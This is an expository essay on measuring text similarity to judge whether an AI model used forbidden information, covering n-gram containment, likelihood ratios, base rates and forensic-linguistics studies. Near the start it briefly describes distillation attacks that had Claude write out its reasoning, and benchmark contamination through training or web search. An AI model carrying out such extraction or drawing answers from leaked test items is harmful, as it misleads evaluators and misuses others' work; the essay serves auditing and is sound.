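# Text similarity as evidence that an AI used forbidden information

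## What it means for one text to derive from another

Text similarity is how much two texts have in common, measured most simply by counting the words and phrases they share. Teachers use it to look for plagiarism, and news agencies can use it to find out which newspapers ran their stories. Forensic linguists, who analyse language as evidence for the courts, use it to argue about whether a police record is genuine. People who audit AI systems now use it too, when a model's output resembles a text the model had no permission to use and they want to know whether the model used it. Such a text is called forbidden information here, whether the ban covers training, a particular task or both. One text derives from another if its author, human or machine, produced it wholly or partly from the other.

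Auditors meet the problem in at least three forms. One is the leaked secret. The solo developer of a small tower defence game said that Google's AI had given a player the name of an unannounced character, "Vantage Tripod", which as far as the developer knew existed only in a private Google Doc; TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* (2026) tells the story. Another is the contaminated evaluation, in which a model has trained on the questions or answers of the benchmark that is supposed to test it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason for dropping a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. Then there is copied reasoning. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of doing this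 to its model Claude without permission, in one case by having Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. (Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses and account data. Similarity between texts played no part in the attribution it describes.)

### Use in training and use during a task

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts the next token of its training text well. To write something new, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, stress that the weights hold statistical relationships and are not a database of documents.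 For some passages, these relationships are strong enough that the model can reproduce the text. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the memorized text.

Forbidden text can reach an output by two routes. It can shape the weights during training, or it can be in the context, which is everything the model has in front of it during a task, including the prompt, attached files, search results, and its own earlier steps. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, separates contamination before an evaluation from contamination during it. Contamination during an evaluation happens easily when a model can search the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research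 opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them.

When an AI uses a text during a task, it often leaves a record, such as a list of the pages it opened, whereas training on a text only alters the model's weights, which nobody can read like a log. A company that denies one kind of use has also not denied the other. Google told reporters that it does not train its foundational models on private Docs, and that search crawlers can index a document if someone shares it publicly and a link appears online. The first statement is about training, but an indexed document could appear in an answer without any training on it. The developer maintained that nobody else had ever received the name, and TechSpot concluded that the evidence did not establish how the AI produced it.

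### Rival explanations of a match

Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, writes that the more similar the wording of two texts, the more likely it is that one derives from the other or that both derive from a third. An AI's output may therefore match a forbidden text because the AI copied that text or because both drew on a common source. If the match comes from a common source that the AI was allowed to read, the AI did nothing wrong in using it.

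Language models have many sources in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares chatbots' legal judgments with people's, raises the possibility that many leading models draw on overlapping collections of scraped web pages. Even people who hold the training data can miss a common source. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, listed the passages it could finish word for word, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them, many because near-duplicates or shorter fragments remained in the data, and others because they were predictable, such as counting sequences.

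A common source also weakens one of the examples in OpenAI's audit. When asked about a task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, Claude Opus 4.5 recited several lines of code and the programmer's comment above them. OpenAI presents this as strong contamination, but the official fix deletes those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and every model tested on the benchmark is given that earlier code. A model that had learned the old code but never seen the fix could also have recited them.

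In independent convergence, two writers facing the same request may use the same words because those words are likely, without drawing on a shared passage. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked many models for a short description of a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching", presumably without either seeing the other's answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or text written by other AI models may lie behind such overlaps, so the line between convergence and a common source is not sharp.

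Some of those words, "iPhone" and "bold", came from the request itself. A prompt that supplies the words is the most ordinary explanation of a match, and it is easy to overlook, especially when the person asking knows the answer. OpenAI used one model, GPT-5, to question others about benchmark tasks, and GPT-5 had the official fixes in front of it, so another model checked each case of strong contamination to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. In one exchange the hint included the words "username is None", and GPT-5.2 produced the new condition from the official fix, `if username is None or password is None`. Only the half about the password can count as evidence of training, because the hint had supplied the rest, and a competent programmer might guess that half. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is harder to explain this way. Its prompt gave no details of the task beyond the benchmark's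 name and the task's identifier, yet the model returned the exact new pattern for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change.

Even after an auditor has ruled out common sources, convergence and the prompt, a match doesn't show which text came first. Coulthard gives the example of a 1978 English murder case in which the police had a confession by Patrick Molloy and a record of an interview with him, in nearly the same words. The police said that the interview came first. Molloy said that it never took place and that officers had made up the record from his confession. The shared wording fits both accounts, so Coulthard infers the order from questions that fit their answers badly. After Molloy describes men "shouting at each other", the officer asks "Who said what?" "Said" is an odd verb to choose unless the officer already knew that the next line was "I heard Jimmy say". With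 AI, the reverse order is a practical worry because people draft documents with chatbots, so a phrase in a private file may have come from a model in the first place.

### Measuring surface similarity

Surface similarity is overlap in the words or characters of two texts, as opposed to their ideas. The usual measures come from work on plagiarism and journalism. Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues (2002), in *Measuring Text Reuse*, tried several of them on British newspaper stories and the news agency copy behind them, as part of a project called METER. They illustrate rewriting with one sentence of agency copy and a tabloid's version of it, set side by side here in pieces:

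| Agency copy | Tabloid rewrite | Words in common |
|---|---|---|
| A drink-driver who ran | A DRUNK driver who ploughed | a; driver who |
| into the Queen Mother's | into the Queen Mother's | all four |
| official Daimler | limo | none |
| was fined £700 and banned | was fined £700 and banned | all five |
| from driving | (left out) | none |
| for two years | for two years | all three |
| (nothing) | yesterday | none |

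The scores depend on how one counts words. If we ignore capitals, split "drink-driver" at the hyphen, and treat "Mother's" and "£700" as one word each, the agency sentence has 21 words and the rewrite has 19, with no word repeated within either.

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Containment is the share of one text's distinct n-grams that also occur in the other. If *A* is the suspected source, *B* the text under suspicion, and $S_n$ the set of distinct n-grams in each, then

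$$C_n(A,B)=\frac{|S_n(A)\cap S_n(B)|}{|S_n(B)|}$$

Fifteen of the tabloid's 19 words occur in the agency copy, so $C_1 = 15/19$, or 0.79. Of its 18 two-word runs, 10 occur there (0.56), and of its 17 three-word runs, 6 do (0.35). For six-word runs, the score is zero. Counting "drink-driver" as one word removes the match on "driver" and lowers $C_1$ to 14/19, so scores from studies that count differently may not be comparable. Swapping the two texts changes the single-word score to 15/21 because the agency sentence is longer, so this difference doesn't show who copied from whom.

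A hapax is a word that a text uses only once. Coulthard gives more weight to shared hapaxes because writers repeat the words their topic requires, while a word used only once is more likely to be a free choice. He counts words that occur once in both texts. Clough and colleagues count words that occur once in the newspaper story and at least once in the agency copy, because agencies repeat words when they reissue a story as it develops. In the single-sentence example, both versions again give 15/19 because every word is a hapax. The measure is only useful for texts long enough to repeat their topic words.

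Greedy string tiling finds the longest run of words the two texts share, marks it as a tile, and repeats the search among the unused words until no shared run meets a preset minimum length. The score is the fraction of the suspected text's words that the tiles cover. With a minimum of three words, the tiles here are "was fined £700 and banned", "into the Queen Mother's" and "for two years", which cover 12 of 19 words (0.63). With a minimum of one, "driver who" and "a" are added and the score returns to 0.79. Because each tile can match anywhere in the source, a writer can't hide copying by moving a paragraph.

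The simplest measure is the longest run of words the two texts share, here the five words from "was" to "banned". Wang and colleagues use a version of it, divided by the length of the question, to judge whether a web page contains a benchmark question. They add a separate check by a language model, because a page can contain the question without giving the answer.

The choice of minimum length is partly a matter of taste. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), a study that searches large text collections for songs and books, splits words at spaces and keeps the punctuation. It ignores runs shorter than five words because they so often recur by coincidence. Under that rule, 5 of the tabloid sentence's 19 words are covered, by a single run of the minimum length. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4's developers looked for overlaps of 50 characters, and the two sentences share none that long.

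The longest run of shared words is also not the best evidence in this pair, because any reporter in court that day had to convey that the driver was fined £700 and banned, and those are the stock words for it. "Ploughed" and "limo" restate the agency's own details but add nothing to the score.

### Errors and controls

A test flags a text when its similarity score is above a threshold. A false positive is a flagged text that does not derive from the suspected source, and a false negative is an unflagged text that does. With three-word containment as the score, a threshold of 0.3 catches the tabloid sentence but a threshold of 0.4 misses it. The lower threshold will also produce more false positives. The probability that a flagged text derives from the source also depends on the base rate, which is how common derivation is among the texts tested, and on the likelihood ratio, which is how much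 more probable the match is with derivation than without.

A text can derive from another without sharing any words with it, and a threshold on shared words will miss such cases. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a secret word, were told not to reveal it, and then wrote a story. The word never appeared in any story, but it still affected the writing. For every model except DeepSeek, stories written to hide the secret resembled it less than unrelated stories did, because the models had avoided the subject.

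False positives are easier to measure, because the same test can be run on material that cannot have been copied, as a negative control. A second game developer tried something similar in August 2026, after she asked Gemini for ideas for her game and found that they matched her private design document almost completely. InternetUA's *Gemini міг злити приватні дані з Google Docs* ("Gemini may have leaked private data from Google Docs", 2026) reports that she then put the same questions to Claude, which has no access to Google's services, and got generic ideas unrelated to the document. This weakens the explanation that her questions gave the ideas away. But Claude and Gemini differ in much more than access to her files, and she judged the resemblance herself, knowing which answer came from which model.

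A control can also be too easy to pass. Jiang and colleagues scored how close in meaning different answers to the same prompt were. For reference, they also reported scores for randomly paired answers, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that answers to unrelated prompts were bound to look different. They compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, a level the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence. Same-prompt pairs in general still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect was smaller under the stricter control but did not disappear. For the game developer, an equally strict control would be to ask Gemini the same questions about a similar game whose design document had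 never been in a Google account.

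## What a match can prove in theory, and how base rates change it

An auditor would not need controls if some matches were too long to arise by chance. Coulthard argues that such matches exist and can be quite short. He starts from the principle, which linguists call the uniqueness of utterance, that people hardly ever put the same thing in the same words twice, even when one person describes the same event on two occasions. If that is right, two people almost never produce the same long run of words independently.

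### Why long matches are rare

The argument draws on two principles from the linguist John Sinclair. The open-choice principle is that a writer picks each word from all the words that grammar allows at that point. The idiom principle is that a writer joins ready-made phrases such as "if I could". Ordinary sentences mix the two. A short run of words may be a single stock phrase, but a longer run probably contains several free choices, and a second writer would have to make all the same choices to match it.

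Coulthard illustrated this with a sentence from disputed police records, "I asked her if I could carry her bags". He searched Google for longer and longer openings of the sentence. The last column shows each result count divided by the one above it.

| Words searched | Google hits | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| I asked | 2,170,000 | |
| I asked her | 284,000 | 13% |
| I asked her if | 86,000 | 30% |
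| I asked her if I | 10,400 | 12% |
| I asked her if I could | 7,770 | 75% |
| I asked her if I could carry | 7 | 0.09% |
| I asked her if I could carry her | 4 | 57% |
| I asked her if I could carry her bags | 0 | 0% |

Three quarters of the hits for "I asked her if I" continue with "could", so a match on that word adds very little evidence. Adding "carry" after "could" reduces the number of hits by a factor of more than 1,000, so a match on that word adds much more. Coulthard compares the rarity of such strings to the probabilities that DNA experts present in court.

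*Optimising and Automating the Choice of Search Strings when Investigating Possible Plagiarism* (Culwin and Child, 2010) tests how common six-word phrases are online. Culwin and Child took three random six-word phrases from each of 59 documents, mostly academic articles and Wikipedia entries, and searched Google for all 177. Forty phrases had no hits, 74 had one, 39 had between two and ten, and 24 had more than ten, including 12 with more than a thousand. So most six-word phrases are rare, but about one in seven is not. Culwin and Child conclude that if a student's essay shares a six-word phrase with another text, and a search shows the phrase to be unique or nearly so, one can assume beyond reasonable doubt that the student copied it. They add that it would be most unreasonable to punish anyone for a single phrase.

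Marquina and Queralt (2014), in *Similarity Threshold to Detect Plagiarism in Spanish*, repeated Coulthard's procedure on 60 Spanish sentences, adding a word at a time until the string was unique. This took 5.65 words on average, with a range of 2 to 11, and they recommend treating matches of five or more words as suspicious. That threshold looks low, because 31 of the 60 sentences were still not unique after five words. They had also rejected sentences containing idioms or common word combinations beforehand, which removed the strings most likely to recur.

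### What a search count leaves out

A search count of zero does not mean that a phrase has zero probability, and the count itself may be wrong. Every phrase in Culwin and Child's test came from an existing document, so their 40 empty searches show only that Google did not find the text. The larger counts were unreliable too. "Likely to pervert" had 2,120 hits and "likely to pervert the" had 1,194,000, although every page with the longer phrase must also contain the shorter one. On another day the counts were 332,000 and 188,000. Culwin and Child point out that Google estimates large totals instead of counting them.

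Even a perfect count would only show how rare a phrase is across the whole web. The auditor needs the chance that a second writer would use it without copying, given what that writer had to say. A man telling the police that he offered to help a woman with her luggage is far more likely than a random web page to use the phrase "I asked her if I could carry her bags". The topic makes "carry" and "bags" likely, yet Coulthard's count fell sharply when "carry" was added.

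Genre can make much longer matches likely. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes a check of machine-generated programming exercises against HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. Four of the problems shared a run of 13 words with an exercise. The researchers looked at the pairs and classed all four as false positives. One of the problems begins "You are given a non-empty list of positive integers", a standard way to open such a task. The researchers were checking their own training data and had an interest in this answer, but a match on that opening would be weak evidence whoever did the checking.

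Length is also a poor guide to rarity. Culwin and Child found 718,000 hits for "That would be an ecumenical matter", a catchphrase from the television comedy *Father Ted*, and none for "That would be a parochial matter". Their search for "It is possible by chance alone" returned three documents, none a copy of another, so several people had probably written this unremarkable six-word phrase independently. One remedy is to discard phrases that a whole field uses. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) ignores any seven-word run found in articles by four or more groups of authors with no members in common. This filter would also discard a passage that four such groups had copied.

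People reuse their own phrases, so the claim that even one person words things differently each time is too strong. In *Using word n-grams to identify authors and idiolects*, Wright (2017) studied emails by 176 employees of the energy company Enron. He took batches of emails from 12 of them, hid the names, and looked for the employee whose remaining emails had the largest proportion of word strings in common with each batch. This method picked the right person in 64% of 3,000 tests. Four-word strings did best, at 70.5%, compared with 66.5% for six-word strings. Wright suggests that longer strings are more distinctive but that people repeat them less often. He links these habits to routine, since people who often face the same situation settle on the same words for it. Two texts by one author can therefore match without either being the source of the other.

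### The likelihood ratio

These objections all concern the same missing number, the probability of the match if nobody copied. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, explains that an expert has to assess the evidence under two hypotheses, one in which the suspect is its source and one in which someone else is. For copying, the comparison is

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{derived})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{not derived})}$$

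where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the match is no evidence either way, however exact it is. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) calls the top of the fraction similarity and the bottom typicality. A search for plagiarism that reports only how much two texts share has measured the first and left out the second.

The ratio also depends on which innocent explanation the auditor uses in the denominator. For the Astropy lines that Claude recited in OpenAI's audit, the ratio may be very high if the alternative is a programmer who had never seen the library, but it is close to 1 if the alternative is a model that had read only the pre-fix code.

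Estimating the bottom number requires comparable texts that are known not to derive from the source. Grant warns that for writing, even defining the relevant population can be hard. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* tests how much a poor choice of comparison texts matters, although it studies authorship instead of copying. Its system compared pairs of Amazon reviews, one about a beauty product and the other about a film or television programme, and gave a likelihood ratio for whether the same person wrote both. To convert its scores into ratios, the system needed reference pairs whose authorship was known.

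In *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, when the reference pairs had the same mismatch of topics as the test pairs, the likelihood ratios that pointed the wrong way mostly stayed within a factor of 100. With reference pairs on closer topics (household goods and electronics), the system could still tell same-author pairs from the rest about as well as before, but it exaggerated the ratios, including the wrong ones, so much that they were no longer useful evidence by the study's measure. Reference pairs on a random mixture of topics also made the ratios worse. The paper therefore recommends reference texts that reproduce the conditions of the case. An auditor with a suspicious design document would need other design documents for similar products, because a general sample of the web would make the match look rarer than it is.

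### From the ratio to a conclusion

A likelihood ratio gives the strength of the evidence, and the probability of copying also depends on how plausible copying was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a text is derived divided by the probability that it is not:

$$\text{odds after the match}=\text{odds before the match}\times LR$$

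A hypothetical test flags 50% of derived texts and 2% of all others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 50/2, or 25. If the base rate is 1%, meaning that 1% of the texts tested are derived, the odds that a text is derived are 1:99 before the test. A flag multiplies those odds by 25, giving 25:99, a probability of about 20%. If the base rate is instead 77%, as it might be among newspapers that all buy copy from the same agency, a flag raises the odds from 77:23 to about 84:1, a probability of about 99%.

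| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 77% |
|---|---|---|
| Derived texts | 100 | 7,700 |
| Derived texts flagged | 50 | 3,850 |
| Other texts | 9,900 | 2,300 |
| Other texts flagged | 198 | 46 |
| Flagged texts that are derived | 20% | 99% |
| Unflagged texts that are derived | 0.5% | 63% |

Both columns use the same test. When copying is rare, false alarms outnumber real cases by about four to one. If it is common, nearly every flag is correct, but a clean result is weak evidence against copying because the test misses half of the derived texts.

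The 2% false-positive rate is the probability that a writer who did not copy will be flagged. The probability that a flagged writer did not copy is much higher in the 1% column, at 80%. Lawyers and statisticians call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. A comparison with DNA makes the mistake easy, because a phrase that one writer in a million would use sounds like odds of a million to one against innocence. The flag is still useful even though most flagged texts are innocent, because it raises the probability of copying from 1% to 20%, which is a good reason to look further.

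If 1% of texts are derived, a match would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 to make derivation 95% probable. A test that catches half of the derived texts would reach that ratio only if it flagged no more than about one in 3,800 of the others. Few auditors have enough controls to establish a rate that low. Finding no false positives among 100 controls isn't enough, because a test with a false-positive rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Coulthard knows of no errors in plagiarism cases, but he concedes that the error rate for a single short string still has to be tested.

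*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* says that an expert in a trial should report only the ratio, because the odds beforehand depend on the rest of the evidence, which the judge or jury must weigh. Auditors of AI systems often have to estimate both the ratio and the odds beforehand. Those odds should depend heavily on access. Copying is very unlikely if the document was on a computer that the AI never accessed and that supplied none of its training data, and much more likely if the document was among the files the AI had open. An auditor who can't defend any single base rate can still report the ratio and work out the conclusion for several base rates, as the table does for two.

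### Searching many pairs

The odds beforehand become very small when the match comes from a wide search. Suppose a company compares 10,000 AI outputs with 10,000 secrets. That makes 100 million pairs, and if each unrelated pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, about 100 will match by coincidence. If the AI has leaked exactly one of the secrets, the search returns about 101 matches, and only one is real.

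If a real leak always produces a match, each match has a likelihood ratio of a million. That would be overwhelming evidence for a pair the company already had good reason to suspect. But for a pair drawn blindly from 100 million, the prior odds of a leak were about 1 in 100 million, and by Bayes' rule the match raises them to only about 1 in 100. To expect no more than 0.01 coincidental matches in the whole search, the company would need a test with a false-positive rate of one in ten billion.

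Such a search can happen without anyone intending it. Many people ask chatbots about their own unpublished projects, and those who get unremarkable answers have nothing to report. When a developer reports that an AI knew the name of a secret character, an outsider doesn't know how many unremarkable answers went unreported. It helps to treat the first match as a lead and test the AI on details that played no part in raising the suspicion, such as others from the same document. If the first match was a coincidence, there is no particular reason for the AI to get those right.

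The amount of text matters as well as the number of secrets. *The quoter model* (2017), a mathematical study of how written information spreads between people, includes a formula for accidental matches. Let $d$ be the chance that two words drawn at random, with common words drawn more often, are the same word. If someone writes $m$ new words and $t$ words of earlier text are available to match, the expected number of places where all $m$ agree is

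$$t\,d^{m}$$

Setting this equal to 1 gives the longest match to expect by chance, $\ln t/\ln(1/d)$. With an illustrative $d$ of 0.01, that is three words for a million words of earlier text and six for a trillion. A six-word match would be striking between two essays, but by this formula it is roughly what to expect by chance when the same few words are compared with a trillion words of text.

The formula treats each word as an independent draw, but words in real text depend on their neighbours. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) estimates how far this dependence extends in 21 text samples, with results from about 5 to 59 words and a median of 9. It advises designers of plagiarism software to allow for this dependence before judging shorter matches. Chance matches in real prose should therefore be longer than the formula predicts.

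### Why matches can't simply be multiplied

Dependence is a bigger problem when an auditor combines several matches. If two matches each have a likelihood ratio of 25 and are independent, the combined ratio is 625, which raises the probability that the AI used the forbidden information from a base rate of 1% to 86%. If the second match was certain to occur given the first, the combined ratio is still 25 and the probability is still 20%.

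Matches between texts are seldom independent. A shared run of six words contains two runs of five words and three runs of four, which add no further evidence. Separate phrases can be connected too. In the drink-driving story, once "was fined £700 and banned" matches, a match on "for two years" is unsurprising, because a report of the ban would normally give its length.

The same problem arises with several tests of one text. Patrick Juola, a computer scientist who analyses disputed authorship, gives the arithmetic in his slides *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*. If each test is wrong 30% of the time, the error rate is 9% when two independent tests agree (0.3²) and 2.7% when three do (0.3³). Juola then mentions his analysis of a detective novel that J. K. Rowling had published under another name, in which four tests gave similar results, and says that the error probability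 is easy to calculate. By the same multiplication, it would be 0.8%.

That figure requires four tests that make unrelated mistakes. Juola's approach uses different features of the same texts, such as characters, words and phrases. These features overlap, because an author who repeats a phrase also repeats its words and letters. If a second test made every mistake the first made, the error rate would stay at 30%. If it was wrong in 80% of the cases where the first was wrong, both would be wrong 24% of the time. The slides do specify independent tests, but the only way to find out how close a set of tests comes to independence is to try the whole set on texts whose origin is known.

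Sometimes one can count the combination directly instead of multiplying. Coulthard did this with a story by an 11-year-old girl that suddenly changed style. More than half a million web pages contained both "flashing" and "clear". When he added two more pairs of words from the story, 360 pages contained all six, and the first 13 were copies of the W. H. Auden poem from which the girl had taken her lines. This count already reflects any tendency of the six words to occur together, so it doesn't require an assumption of independence. It still has the weaknesses of web page counts described above.

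### Where language models break the assumptions

The uniqueness argument depends on writers choosing freely among many possible words. Culwin and Child illustrate this with Shakespeare's "Once more unto the breach dear friends". They list alternatives for each part of the line, arrive at 12,600 possible sentences, and give each a probability of 0.00008 if all choices are equally likely. But the choices are far from equally likely: "dear friends" had 4,730,000 hits on Google, while "cherished soldiers" had 281.

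A long match in a predictable passage can contain almost no free choices. Suppose two writers independently choose six words, each from ten options. If all ten options are equally likely, the writers agree on a given word one time in ten and on all six one time in a million. If both writers pick the same favourite 90% of the time, they agree on a given word about 81% of the time and on all six about 28% of the time. Some software always picks a language model's most likely word, so the same model given exactly the same context should produce exactly the same text.

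The argument also depends on the writers working separately. Linguists explain each person's distinctive wording by differences in parents, schools and jobs. Language models with overlapping training data lack such differences. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the opening "Elevate your iPhone with our". A low web count for that phrase would not have shown how readily models produce it. Measuring that would require putting the same request many times to models that had no access to the suspected source.

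If a chatbot helped write the private document, the two texts in effect share an author, and the comparison is more like the one involving Wright's emails than a case of plagiarism. The texts may match because the model has the same writing habits both times, even if it had no access to the document when it wrote the other text.

Repeating a test on a model does not produce independent evidence either. Ten answers containing the same suspicious phrase rule out chance, but a model that often uses the phrase would produce it ten times even without the forbidden information. Similarly, an auditor who asks three chatbots whether one text copies another should not multiply their error rates the way Juola's example does, because chatbots trained on similar data may all mistake the same stock phrase for copying.

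## Controlled tests on human texts

An auditor can measure a test's error rates only on texts of known origin, some derived from a source and some not. In an early comparison, *Textual kidnapping*, Johnson (1997) counted the vocabulary shared by three student essays suspected of plagiarism. According to Coulthard, they had 72 different content words in common in their first 500 words. Three other essays from the same batch, whose writers had not colluded, had only 13 in common, most of them central to the topic.

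Counting shared words can catch copying that a search for long phrases would miss. Two of the suspect essays used "a multi-racial, multi-cultural nation". In the passages Coulthard quotes, the third essay never shares more than three words in a row with either of them. He would still call it plagiarism if the rest of the essay overlapped as much as those passages do.

The gap between 72 and 13 is large, but there was only one group of each kind. One innocent group isn't enough to estimate how often three honest students would share 30 words, or 72. The suspect essays had also presumably drawn suspicion because they looked alike, so a high count was likely.

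Later work by Woolls, who writes software for comparing texts, put more weight on shared hapaxes, which are words that appear exactly once in each text. Coulthard, summarising this work, says two writers are so unlikely to choose several of the same words independently, and use each only once, that one can ignore the possibility. He reports no error rate for the method. A version of it that Clough and colleagues tried on newspaper stories made many mistakes.

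Juola's *How Much Overlap Means Plagiarism?* gives a better idea of how much honest writers' texts overlap. He used texts by 91 people who had each written directions between two points on a map and a recipe for lemonade. He compared all 4,095 pairs of texts for each task using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of different words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. The directions averaged 0.21, with a maximum of 0.52, and the recipes averaged 0.19, with a maximum of 0.57. Juola concludes that an overlap of 60% would be noteworthy and would probably involve some kind of misconduct.

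A threshold of 0.6 would have flagged none of these pairs. But the pairs come from only 91 people, each of whom appears in 90 pairs per task, so they are much weaker evidence than 4,095 independent pairs would be. The texts were also short, averaging 63 and 87 words. Because nobody in the study copied, the study can't measure how many copies the threshold would miss. The tabloid's drink-driving sentence and the agency's share 15 of their 25 different words, a score of exactly 0.60, so a slightly freer rewrite would have fallen below the threshold.

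Practitioners judge similarity by rules of thumb. Turell and Rosso, in *Computational approaches to plagiarism detection and authorship attribution in real forensic cases*, cite evidence that a similarity of up to 35% is normal and up to 50% is not unusual, with suspicion growing above that. The threshold rises to 70% for two translations of the same work, which share a source. A threshold set with one program may be wrong for another, because scores depend on the software. When Turell and Rosso tested material from real cases, three programs gave the same section scores of 98%, 87% and 78%.

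### Newspaper stories and agency copy

The METER project, the source of the drink-driving example, ran a much larger test. It collected 944 stories from nine British newspapers that subscribed to the Press Association, a news agency, along with the agency's copy on the same events. Trained journalists judged that 300 of the stories derived wholly from the agency, 438 partly, and 206 not at all.

Clough and colleagues then tested whether software could reproduce these labels for the nearly 770 stories about law and the courts. They measured how similar each story was to the agency copy and gave the scores to a statistical classifier. They trained it on nine tenths of the stories, tested it on the remaining tenth, and rotated the tenths until it had classified every story. With the best combination of measures, the classifier sorted the stories as follows.

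| Journalists' label | Classified as wholly derived | Classified as partly derived | Classified as not derived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly derived | 203 | 79 | 3 | 285 |
| Partly derived | 55 | 192 | 53 | 300 |
| Not derived | 4 | 70 | 109 | 183 |

Clough and colleagues report their results as F1 scores. Precision, *P*, is the share of the stories put in a category that belong there. Recall, *R*, is the share of the stories belonging to a category that the classifier puts there. F1 combines them:

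$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The classifier labeled 262 stories as wholly derived, 203 of them correctly, so its precision was 77%. The category actually contained 285 stories, so its recall was 71% and its F1 was 0.74. Averaged over the three categories and ten repetitions of the experiment, F1 was 0.664, about twice the baseline of 0.333.

In the same paper, Clough and colleagues got a much higher score, 0.926, for telling wholly derived stories from non-derived ones. They used sentence alignment, which pairs each newspaper sentence with up to three agency sentences that best match it, counting shared phrases, words with the same stem, and synonyms. A story's score is the proportion of its sentences that have a match. But the task left out every partly derived story, and those are hard to classify. When the researchers put them back and tested only whether a story was derived at all, the best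 F1 fell to 0.763.

F1 also does not show the false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from the table. Of the 183 stories that journalists considered independent, the classifier labelled 74 (40%) as wholly or partly derived. It gave one of those two labels to 90% of the stories that did derive from the agency. Such a flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 90/40, or about 2.2, which would raise a base rate of 1% to about 2%.

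The "wholly derived" label alone is much better evidence. The classifier gave it to 44% of all derived stories and 2% of the independent ones, a likelihood ratio of about 20. Clough and colleagues wanted to help the agency monitor the use of its copy, so they preferred mistakes to fall in the middle category. But that category included 70 independent stories, and anyone who treated it as proof of copying would falsely accuse the newspapers that ran them.

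### Why longer phrases did worse

Earlier studies had distinguished copied texts from independent ones by looking for shared runs of at least three words. In METER, longer runs made the results worse. Containment scored an average F1 of 0.638 with single words and 0.601 with three-word runs. String tiling scored 0.625 with a minimum tile length of one word and 0.620 with a minimum of three. The best single measure, at 0.646, was the share of words used only once in a story that also appeared in the agency copy. It was not significantly better than sentence alignment, which scored 0.645.

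Clough and colleagues give two reasons for this. Journalists who use agency copy nearly always reword it, which breaks up the long runs and lowers the scores of derived stories. Independent stories about the same event often share runs of three or more words, for instance because they quote the same person, and these shared runs raise their scores. Both effects make the two groups harder to separate.

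If rewording is part of the problem, a program that allows for it should do better. *Detecting Text Reuse with Modified and Weighted N-grams* (Nawab, Stevenson and Clough, 2012) describes one built for the same court stories. The program looked for exact phrases and for versions of them with a word left out or replaced by a synonym. For example, it could drop "also" from a newspaper's "was also fined £700" to match the agency's "was fined £700". It also gave more weight to rare phrases, using probabilities estimated from about 800,000 news articles.

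When the task was only to decide whether a story was derived at all, ordinary phrase matching scored an F1 of 0.732. Weighting phrases by rarity raised this to 0.746, matching altered phrases raised it to 0.865, and doing both raised it to 0.882. Rarity helped less than one might expect from the uniqueness argument, perhaps because the rare phrases in a court report include names, charges and quotations that every reporter covering the case would use. With three categories, the best score was only 0.683.

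### How reliable are the journalists' labels?

The journalists read each story to decide whether it was derived, but nobody watched the reporters at work. The journalists could therefore have classed a story as non-derived when the reporter had read the agency copy and then written afresh, or as derived when the reporter had taken the same quotations from the same hearing. They also relied partly on the resemblances that the software measures, so a high score may reflect only that overlap.

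Bär, Zesch and Gurevych (2012), in *Text Reuse Detection Using a Composition of Text Similarity Measures*, checked how consistent such judgments are. They used 253 METER stories that each had a single possible agency source. Only one person had originally labelled each story, so they asked three more people to label them. All three agreed on 61% of the stories. Agreement beyond chance was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they call moderate.

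Bär and colleagues' own program combined measures of content, sentence structure and style. It missed 30 of the 181 derived stories and wrongly flagged 20 of the 72 non-derived ones, a false-positive rate of 28%. Because the labels are so uncertain, some of these apparent errors may be labelling mistakes, but others are clearly the program's. For example, it missed the reuse in a story about the singer Liam Gallagher, which was about four times as long as the agency text, because the many added facts diluted the overlap. Bär and colleagues suggest comparing texts section by section, which would also help with a long AI answer that takes one paragraph from a forbidden source.

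### Texts rewritten to order

Researchers can avoid the labeling problem by telling people whether to copy. Clough and Stevenson did this in 2011 with 19 participants and five questions about computer science, such as "What is dynamic programming?" The participants wrote some answers by cutting and pasting from a Wikipedia article, some by revising it lightly or heavily, and some without using it. This produced 57 derived answers and 38 independent ones.

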